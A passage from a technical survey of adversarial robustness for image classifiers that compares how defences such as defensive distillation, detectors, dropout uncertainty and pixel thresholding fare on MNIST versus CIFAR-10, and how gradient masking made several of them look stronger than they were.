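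Papernot and colleagues had noticed the tiny gradients and considered them a success. On CIFAR-10, distillation at *T* = 100 raised the number of test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. They concluded that the network had become smoother and that attackers would need to change images more. They showed that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the logits stay the same, but training changes the logits, and the finished network runs at temperature 1. They expected the trained weights to preserve the smoothness at that temperature, and acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

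### Repairing the attack

Papernot and his co-authors argued that existing attacks were close to optimal against any model, and that it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the distillation. Within months, Carlini and Wagner found a way by dividing the logits by *T* before the softmax, which brought the gradients back to a normal size. They also changed the formula that ranks the pixels and altered one pixel at a time instead of two.

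On an MNIST network distilled at *T* = 100, the modified attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.6% of the image. On an undefended network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. These figures don't establish that distillation made the network easier to attack, because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distillation and acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair. They concluded only that distillation made the network no more secure.

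JSMA also failed on distilled networks, even though its original form avoids the vanishing gradients by using the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner attributed this failure to JSMA treating all changes in the logits as equally important. A logit that rises from −100 to −90 still gives a probability of practically zero, but JSMA may reject a useful pixel because of it. They argued that larger logits make this flaw worse. That cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number does not change how JSMA ranks the pixels.

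Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also protected networks against FGSM. Dividing the logits by *T* did not make FGSM effective again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A tester who had tried only FGSM, even with this correction, would still have concluded that the defence worked.

The C&W attack defeated defensive distillation. Its penalty compares logits and never uses the softmax, so saturated probabilities do not stop it. It found adversarial examples for every image that Carlini and Wagner tried on the distilled networks, in the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. When the attack targeted randomly chosen wrong labels on MNIST, distillation raised the average number of changed pixels from 16 to 19, the average ℓ∞ change from 0.16 to 0.18, and the average ℓ2 change by a quarter.

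These gains are small. Even the hardest wrong label to reach took an average ℓ∞ change of only 0.25, within the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the ℓ2 change that the C&W attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often without making the network more robust.

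### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Defensive distillation is a clear case of gradient masking, because its useless gradients hid adversarial examples that still existed. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a paper by several of the defence's inventors. Their FGSM attacks failed when computed directly on distilled MNIST networks. They then trained a substitute, an ordinary network that learns to copy the target's predictions, and computed adversarial examples on that. These examples fooled the distilled networks at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100).

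Other attacks that avoid the distilled network's gradients also work. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an undefended network, and when that network misclassified them with high enough confidence, all of them transferred to the distilled network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that needs only the model's final answer for each image, and it also broke distilled networks. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

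Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described how masking shows up in test results. Three of the signs are easy to look for in a published table:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An attack such as PGD searches more of the allowed region than FGSM, so it should cause at least as many errors. If it causes fewer, it has probably got stuck.
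- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, so this should never happen if the white-box attack works properly. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* has a large example on MNIST. A network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of images under direct FGSM at ε = 0.3, and 38.54% when the examples came from a substitute.
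- **Accuracy stays high at absurd budgets.** With no limit on the changes, an attacker can replace a 7 with a 3, so every attack should succeed. If accuracy stays well above zero, the attack is failing.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case. A result without them could still come from masking.

Masking can also occur in networks that have no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on US ballots. Like MNIST, this is an easy task with small greyscale images, and nearly all the classifiers' validation accuracies on plain bubbles were above 99.9%. When the team attacked a 20-layer network with PGD, starting from 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images.

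As in distillation, the cause was that the network was so confident that its probabilities had rounded to 1 and 0. Some of the classifiers even appeared partly robust to changes of unlimited size. An attack based on logits solved the problem, as it had for distillation. A linear model trained on the same bubbles had no zero gradients. For MNIST, this means high clean accuracy can by itself weaken an attack, and the undefended network in a comparison may need the same scrutiny as the defended one.

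### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues then checked how common the problem was by examining nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness, and none offered a proof. Seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defence makes the gradients useless. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defences' inventors had chosen.

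The seven defences disrupted the gradients in three ways. Some used operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run was not a reliable guide to the next. The rest passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients become extremely small or extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that use rounding and similar steps. BPDA runs the real defence to get the model's output, but replaces the rounding or similar step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. For random defences, an attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For defences with long computations, an attacker can search over a different set of variables that avoids the long chain of steps.

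Thermometer encoding, one of the defences with a rounding-like step, shows how misleading the original accuracy figures could be. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which cut-offs the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The defence's original evaluation already contained a warning sign, because a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack, which reduced it only to 80%.

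Two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the new attacks did not overturn their claims.

If a defence claimed robustness on MNIST and on another dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one. This is a sensible way to test a general claim, since a defence that fails on photographs does not work in general, even if it works on digits. But it means the study provides little evidence about MNIST. A defence that scored 0% on CIFAR-10 might still keep some real robustness on nearly black-and-white images, where simple thresholding already helps.

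Of the seven defences, Athalye and colleagues tested only Defense-GAN on MNIST, and their new attacks broke it only partially. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic digits. It searches for the generated digit closest to each input and classifies that digit instead. In the original evaluation, a C&W attack with no limit on the ℓ2 change fooled the most vulnerable version on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

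Athalye and colleagues showed that Defense-GAN's generator can produce adversarial digits. If the defence always found the closest generated digit, it would leave these digits unchanged and misclassify them. The researchers found such a digit for every image they attacked, with changes only about 1.5 times as large as those that fooled an undefended network. In practice, the search is imperfect and often moves the image to a different digit shape, which makes the attack fail. A BPDA attack on the real system reduced its accuracy to 55%, with ℓ2 changes of up to about 4. That 55% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and part of it comes from errors in the defence's search.

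### The same mistake in 2024

Researchers still find gradient masking in new defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Replacing the gradient of the compression step with random noise gave comparable results, so the real gradient had barely helped the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, found no single procedure for detecting masking across all kinds of model.

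The most detailed recent case is Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted it in 2024. Its evaluation covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of spoken commands.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found several symptoms of masking in Sabre's published results. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy less than one step of FGSM. On spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Reported accuracy was also about 93% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square.

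Sabre's authors replied that a harmful change may exist at ε = 0.5 without any particular attack finding it. That is true, but it means the 93% applies only to the attacks they ran and doesn't measure the model's robustness. They also said they had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work.

The cause was a single line of code. The filter already had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, a tool for getting around gradient masking. This masked the gradient by replacing it with a much worse approximation. When Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation, Sabre's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%. Raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 0%, at ε = 8/255.

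The comparison with other defences had a separate error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the Sabre paper reported an accuracy of about 30% for adversarial training, although the usual figure is around 89%. The researchers said they had trained this baseline against a 7-step PGD attack instead of the usual 40-step one. This may account for the low figure, but it also means they compared Sabre with a weak version of the leading method.

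After the first break, Sabre's developers released a version that rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1. They said this step had always been part of the defence. The rounding code had a gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini used BPDA to correct it, and the attack then succeeded on 21% of MNIST images. He attributes this low rate to the rounding alone, for which an earlier study had reported an attack success rate of 13%. When he rounded the pixels to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time.

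The first of two later versions rounded its inputs in a different place, which made the gradient exactly zero. When Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to 0%. The last version removed all rounding, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 100% under the standard PGD attack. Carlini then reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. He could not repeat the test on MNIST because the changes to the code had reduced that model's clean accuracy to 10%.

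## Ten detectors of adversarial images, on digits and on photographs

A defence can try to detect altered images and refuse to classify them. An attacker then has to get past both the detector and the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the 2017 study that also covered the PCA defence, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and broke them all. They tested most of them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the results can be compared directly between digits and photographs.

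### Three levels of attacker knowledge

The ten methods came from the first seven papers on detection. Three train a network to recognise adversarial examples, three use PCA, two use statistical tests, and two blur the image or add randomness to the network. Carlini and Wagner considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the plain classifier.
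- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and designs the attack around them.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it. This attacker trains a copy on other data and uses it for a transfer attack.

A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks has already failed, because better-informed attackers can use the same images.

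All the attacks were ℓ2 versions of the C&W attack, aimed at a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by mean distortion, the average ℓ2 length of the changes the attack needed. It was 2.05 for the undefended MNIST network. Attacked accuracy would have been less informative, because an attack with no fixed budget nearly always succeeds. Like attacked accuracy, mean distortion can overstate robustness, because a better attack might find smaller changes.

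Detectors also flag some clean images by mistake, and the share of clean images they flag is the false positive rate. A detection rate means little without it, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every image.

### A detector that checked for a blank margin

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, noticed that adversarial images make unusual use of the last principal components, the patterns that hardly vary across the dataset. Their detector works out how much of each component an image contains and divides that amount by the component's usual spread:

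$$z_j = \frac{u_j \cdot (x - \bar{x})}{s_j}$$

Here *u*ⱼ is the *j*-th component, *x̄* is the average training image and *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of that component over the training set. For MNIST, the detector computes the variance of the values from *z*₇₀₀ to *z*₇₈₄ and marks the image as adversarial if the variance is high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel report that the detector achieved a perfect AUROC of 100% on MNIST against both FGSM and an iterative attack. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Every FGSM digit had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

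Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect with their own attack and then looked for its cause. MNIST digits are centred in a larger frame, so pixels near the border are almost always 0. The last 74 principal components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. One faint grey pixel in one training image would contribute far more than that, so these components must mostly describe pixels that are blank throughout the training set.

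Dividing by *s*ⱼ greatly magnifies even a tiny change to such a pixel. If a component's standard deviation is 10⁻¹⁵, an attack that shifts it by 0.01 changes *z*ⱼ by 10¹³. Ordinary attacks aren't designed to avoid the border, and FGSM changes every pixel it can, so the detector is in effect checking whether the margin is still blank.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank margin, and when Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on them, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 100% for FGSM and 92.8% for the iterative attack there. The choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM step of 10/255 gives a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distortion of up to 2.2, while the C&W attack needed an average of 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

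Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to evade their own detector. They added a penalty to the attack that kept the variance close to its normal value, and the search then failed to produce a single adversarial digit. It may have failed because the normal range is so narrow that almost any change to the margin would push the variance outside it. Carlini and Wagner used a simpler attack that changed only the early components and left the last ones as they were. The detector missed the resulting images, and the same approach defeated Bhagoji and colleagues' dimension reduction.

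### Building the detector into the attack

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave an MNIST network an eleventh output for adversarial examples. They trained an ordinary network, computed adversarial examples on it, and trained a new network to put those examples in the extra class. The new network flagged at least 99.78% of FGSM examples at budgets of 0.2 and above. It flagged 83.76% of JSMA examples and about 0.5% of clean digits. The paper's other datasets were Android malware and medical measurements, so it did not test the method on photographs.

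Grosse and colleagues considered attackers who adapt, but mostly those who switch to another standard attack or transfer examples from a substitute network. Even switching attacks could be enough to evade detection. A network trained on FGSM examples flagged only 9.63% of JSMA examples. They later added a footnote acknowledging that optimisation-based attacks defeat the method.

To give the method a better chance, Carlini and Wagner trained it on C&W examples. It then flagged 98.5% of new C&W examples made without knowledge of the detector, and classified half of the rest correctly. When they ran the same attack directly on the eleven-output network, it succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. A limited-knowledge attacker with half the training data succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed without the defence.

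This attack needed no special design, because the detector was part of the classifier. A similar defence by Gong, Wang and Ku uses a separate network as the detector, so the attacker has to deceive two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with one extra class:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for the class "adversarial"} \end{cases}$$

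*Z*_F is the classifier's logits, and *Z*_D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 10. If the detector's output is 0.5, the "adversarial" class gets the highest score, 15. If the output is −0.2, that class gets only 8, so the classifier's original answer stands.

The attacker then runs the ordinary C&W attack on *G*. The penalty now reaches zero only when the target label's score is also at least as high as that of the "adversarial" class. Any image that meets this condition fools the classifier and passes the detector. Gong's detector had caught 98% of the zero-knowledge attacks, but the combined attack succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

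The exact form of *G* matters because no value of the C&W attack's constant *c* works well if the penalty varies over several orders of magnitude during the search. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist. Multiplying the detector's output by the largest logit keeps all the scores on a similar scale.

On CIFAR-10, both defences failed even without an adaptive attack. Detecting 70% of the adversarial examples also meant flagging 40% of the clean photographs. Evading the detectors required less than 5% more distortion.

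Other methods also did much worse once Carlini and Wagner replaced the original attack with a stronger one:

- Metzen and colleagues' detector reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against zero-knowledge C&W attacks, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. An adaptive attack evaded it with 34% more distortion, and the altered photographs still looked unchanged.
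- Li and Li's detector applies PCA to the inner layers and accepts an image only if every one of a series of tests accepts it. Its false positive rate was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, so it would have refused nearly every clean image.
- Li and Li also proposed blurring each image with a 3 × 3 average. This corrected 80% of the zero-knowledge adversarial examples that had only just crossed the boundary. But blurring is equivalent to one more convolutional layer, and an attack computed through that layer needed no extra distortion.
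- Grosse and colleagues' statistical test compares a whole batch of images with clean ones. They had needed 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples to detect an attack on an MNIST network reliably. Carlini and Wagner's examples went undetected in batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

### Kernel density: strong on digits, backwards on photographs

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that an adversarial 7 labelled "3" should not look like a typical 3 to the network. Their detector uses the outputs φ(*x*) of the network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. It measures how near an image lies to the training images *X*ₜ of the class *t* that the network has chosen:

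$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low density means the image is unlike the class the network assigned it to, so the detector flags it.

To evade this detector, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their attack:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - m,\ 0\big)$$

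The attack sets *m* to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty is zero once the altered digit is at least as typical as half of them by this measure. It first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually catches, and then adjusts it until both penalties are zero. A random sample of 100 training images was enough to estimate the density.

The attack worked on MNIST, but the mean distortion rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the tampering. This was the largest increase of any method on MNIST, and it supports the limited claim that the detector made this network harder to attack without visible changes. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector in effect compares each digit with its nearest neighbours in the training set, and similar methods had already done well on MNIST.

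On CIFAR-10 the detector failed against attackers who knew nothing about it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial photograph had a higher density than the original, so the detector rated it as more natural, and no choice of threshold could make the detector useful.

Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, density fell for 92.4% of the images altered by a C&W attack. They used the ℓ0 version, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Its mean ℓ2 distortion was 2.70, about sixteen times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner report for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Larger changes might push a photograph further from its new class. But size can't fully explain the result, because FGSM changes of about the same ℓ2 size reduced the density of only 70.1% of the images. The two teams also used different networks. The reported success on photographs therefore depended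 on the attack and perhaps on the network, and it did not carry over to an attack that made smaller changes.

### Dropout: a larger relative gain on photographs

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. Dropout is often used during training, but the detector keeps it on afterwards and runs each image through the network many times. The output should stay much the same for a clean image and vary more for an adversarial one. The detector adds up the variances of the ten output probabilities and flags the image if the total is too high.

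Carlini and Wagner found that, using 30 runs per image, this detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught 75% of zero-knowledge C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

In their first adaptive attack, they put the uncertainty score into the function *G*, as they had done with Gong's detector, but dropout still caught 60% of the examples. A tester who stopped there could have reported that the detector withstood most white-box attacks. The attack failed because the uncertainty score depends on probabilities instead of logits, so it varied too much for any value of *c* to work.

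The attack that worked did not use the uncertainty score at all. Carlini and Wagner fixed *K* random versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and added up their penalties:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

An image that gets the same wrong label from many random versions will probably get it from the next one too, so its uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean distortion on MNIST was 3.68, again close to the level people notice. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the altered photographs still looked unchanged.

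| Method | Catches zero-knowledge C&W attacks on MNIST | Catches them on CIFAR-10 | Distortion needed to evade it on MNIST (undefended = 1) | Same on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false positives | 1.10 | under 1.05 |
| Separate network (Gong) | 98% | 70%, with 40% false positives | 1.13 | under 1.05 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | yes | no | 1.86 | no evasion needed |
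| Dropout (Feinman) | 75% | 95% | 1.80 | about 5 |

The first three rows fit the view that MNIST makes a defence look stronger than it is, but the Dropout row does not. On photographs, Dropout caught more of the zero-knowledge attacks than it did on digits, and it multiplied the distortion by a much larger factor. A researcher who had tested it only on MNIST would have underestimated both effects.

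The ratio is large partly because undefended CIFAR-10 networks are easy to attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 distortion of 1.1 corresponds to a typical change of 1.1/√3072, or about 0.02 per value, which is roughly 5 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a distortion of 3.68 corresponds to a typical change of 3.68/√784, or about 0.13, which is roughly 34 steps. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible with dropout, although it made the attacker's task five times as hard by one measure.

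Carlini and Wagner explain the increase by noting that an attacker who does not know which units dropout will turn off has to find an image that fools many networks, much as in a transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, transferable adversarial examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken, and they thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work.

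Whether a defence looks stronger on MNIST than on photographs therefore depends on the defence and on the measure. Dropout came much closer to forcing attackers to make visible changes on digits than on photographs.

### How undefended networks compare

Part of the gap between the datasets exists before anyone adds a defence. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained 20 networks of each of three designs on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, using the same starting weights for both datasets. They attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. By this measure, the fully trained MNIST networks were more robust than the CIFAR-10 networks in all three designs.

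They then blended each digit with a photograph in equal parts and trained networks to recognise either the digit or the object. The digit networks were more robust than the object networks, which suggests that the task matters as well as the images. The digit networks were less robust than those trained on plain MNIST, but blending halves the contrast between ink and background. The same perturbation budget is therefore twice as large relative to that contrast, which could explain some of the lost robustness.

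FGSM is a weak attack, but the result suggests that some of the resistance seen on MNIST comes from the digits and would be there without a defence.

### A re-test of dropout in 2024

Researchers later claimed that Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain and average over many possible values, are naturally good at resisting or detecting adversarial examples. Dropout approximates such a network with little compute. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested dropout and three other methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and all but the most compute-intensive on CIFAR-10.

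They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain first and measured accuracy on the rest. A detector's score is this accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

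| Dropout detector | FGSM | PGD | PGD aimed at the detector too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

On both datasets, dropout looks like a good detector against FGSM but did worse than random against PGD, even when the attack ignored the detector. The 75% and 95% that Carlini and Wagner measured for zero-knowledge attacks came from the C&W attack, which tends to stop near the boundary between two labels, where the network is uncertain. PGD can instead push an image far past the boundary, until the network is more confident in the wrong label than it usually is in a correct one.

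Feinman and colleagues' own results had contained a sign of this. When they ran one iterative attack well past the point of misclassification, uncertainty rose for only 60.7% of the MNIST images and 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. Their combined detector still caught most of these examples, because kernel density fell.

In the study by Feng and colleagues, only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat random rejection under the strongest attack, which was aimed at the detector, and it did so only on MNIST. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate way to train a Bayesian network, but it takes the most computation. It scored 60.2% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST, which is worse than random. The study did not test it on CIFAR-10 because it is impractical for larger networks.

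Testing on photographs does not guarantee a sound result either. Feng and colleagues re-examined a 2018 claim by Smith and Gal that dropout uncertainty helps detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. They found several errors in the original code, including one that applied the softmax twice. After they fixed these, the detector did no better than random guessing.

### The case for testing on more than MNIST

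Carlini and Wagner recommended testing new defences on several datasets, not on MNIST alone. They found that methods originally tested only on MNIST typically could not produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, could not detect even FGSM there, or were weaker under attack than the other methods. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time, but expected that better defences might need to be tested on harder datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

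The evidence for this advice comes from a few early methods, several of which had already failed on MNIST when the attacker knew about them. It is strongest for the principal-component detector and kernel density estimation, because their results depended on the dataset. Both caught zero-knowledge attacks on digits but not on photographs.

Later detection papers follow the advice in different ways. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not MNIST, and includes some attacks designed to evade the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

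## Rounding and thresholding pixel values

Rounding every pixel to black or white takes one line of code and no special training. On MNIST, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it works far better than more elaborate defences such as defensive distillation. MNIST digits are already almost black and white, so rounding removes most of what an attacker adds and very little of the digit.

### What a cut-off of 0.5 removes

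One defence turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1. At ε = 0.3, an attack cannot push a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 across this cut-off, so the defence removes every change to blank pixels and solid ink. Only the 6% of pixels in between can cross it, about 47 of the 784 in an average image, and most of them lie along the edges of strokes.

Switching 47 pixels on or off gives at most 2⁴⁷ images, or about 10¹⁴. Without the cut-off, there were more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ even at ε = 0.1. But the smaller number doesn't prove the network is robust. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack needed to change only 16 pixels on average to make an undefended network output a randomly chosen wrong label. That attack could change pixels anywhere in the image, though, while an attacker facing the cut-off can do little more than thicken or thin the strokes.

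Photographs contain far fewer values of exactly 0 or 1 than MNIST images do. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) measured how much these limits restrict an attacker. A value at either limit can move in only one direction, which halves the range of changes an attacker can make to it. For an average CIFAR-10 image, the total restriction equals 84 such halvings, so at most 84 of its 3,072 colour values, or 2.7%, can be exactly 0 or 1. In an MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels have one of these values.

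If a photograph's colour values were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could push 60% of them across a cut-off at 0.5. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attacker could push only about 6% across, much the same share as on MNIST. But rounding the values also destroys much of the photograph. When Ding and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images rounded in this way, clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 98.5% on MNIST.

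Even on MNIST, the protection depends on the norm. The cut-off does not stop an attacker who may change a few pixels completely. In the ℓ2 norm, it even reduces the change needed to flip a pixel, because moving a blank pixel to 0.5 has the same effect as moving it to 1. Thresholding can also remove marks that people use to tell digits apart. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that images people read as a one and a four can become identical after thresholding.

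### How an attacker differentiates through rounding

Rounding also causes gradient masking, because the derivative of the rounded value is zero everywhere except at the cut-off. For example, a pixel that moves from 0.30 to 0.31 still rounds to 0.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, the simplest form of BPDA, which computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. Suppose that an edge pixel has the value 0.45, which rounds to 0, and that the loss would rise if the network received a slightly larger value there. The true gradient for the original pixel is zero, but the straight-through gradient is positive, so the attack raises the pixel by, say, 0.01 per step. The rounded value stays at 0 for four steps and jumps to 1 on the fifth, when the pixel reaches 0.50.

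This gradient is only a rough guide, because it describes the effect of a small change to the network's input, but the actual change is a jump of 1. The jump might lower the loss. An attack that uses the straight-through estimator can therefore still miss adversarial examples.

An attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and running the model again. For the pixel at 0.45, a change of 0.01 has no effect, but a change of 0.1 crosses the cut-off. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, used both methods on a network with rounded inputs and tried several sizes of change. They also used transfer attacks and attacks that need only the model's final answer. They reset every altered pixel to its original value or 0.5, whichever kept its rounded value the same. This makes the alteration smaller without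 affecting the model's decision.

### Two conflicting results

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues rounded the inputs of an MNIST network that had never trained on adversarial examples. When they attacked it with a white-box, iterative version of FGSM at budgets of up to 0.3, its accuracy was at least 88.6%, about the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

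Mądry and colleagues had tried something similar. Their network had learned to threshold pixels during adversarial training, so they copied this and the other techniques they could see into a network by hand. They hoped to get the same robustness without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack made the resulting models misclassify every test image.

The two teams probably used different kinds of threshold. The filters that Mądry and colleagues were copying compute max(0, α*x* − β), where α and β are constants. The output is 0 below a cut-off and rises with *x* above it. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a blank pixel raised to 0.3 still gives 0, as it would with rounding. But if the attacker lowers solid ink from 1 to 0.7, the filter's output falls from 0.7 to 0.4, whereas rounding would have removed the change. If the hand-built models used filters of this form, an attacker could still change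 the filter's output along every stroke, and the later layers had not been adversarially trained to handle such changes.

PGD can run normally against the filter, which has a useful gradient wherever its output is positive. Rounding has no useful gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues do not explain in their short account how their attack got around this. Some of the 88.6% could therefore come from gradient masking.

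After running a wider set of attacks, Schott and colleagues concluded that the network of Mądry and colleagues does little better than simple rounding. Carlini's BPDA attack on the rounded version of Sabre succeeded on only 21% of digits. That is nearly twice the error Tramèr and colleagues found, although on a different model, so their figure may be somewhat optimistic. Schmidt and colleagues came close to the best published results with fixed threshold filters and ordinary training, but at the easier budget of ε = 0.1. These results suggest that full rounding does protect MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and that a one-sided threshold may not. Testing both on the same network with the same attacks would settle the question.

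Tramèr and colleagues also showed how narrow this protection is. They rotated each digit by 20° before running the same attack. The network with rounded inputs and the one from Mądry and colleagues both fell to 65% accuracy, although the rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels, both networks fell below 50%. Part of the fall could come from extra grey pixels, since rotating an image usually blends neighbouring pixels, but they did not test this.

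### Changing the digits instead of the defence

If nearly black-and-white pixels make MNIST easy to defend, then making the digits greyer should weaken the same defence. Ding and colleagues tested this with PGD training. They made several versions of MNIST that people would read the same way, then trained and tested a new network on each.

One version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. The others smoothed the digits: each pixel took either its own value or the average of the pixels around it, whichever was higher. This leaves the ink intact and surrounds it with grey. For CIFAR-10 they went the other way and pushed colour values towards 0 and 1, using

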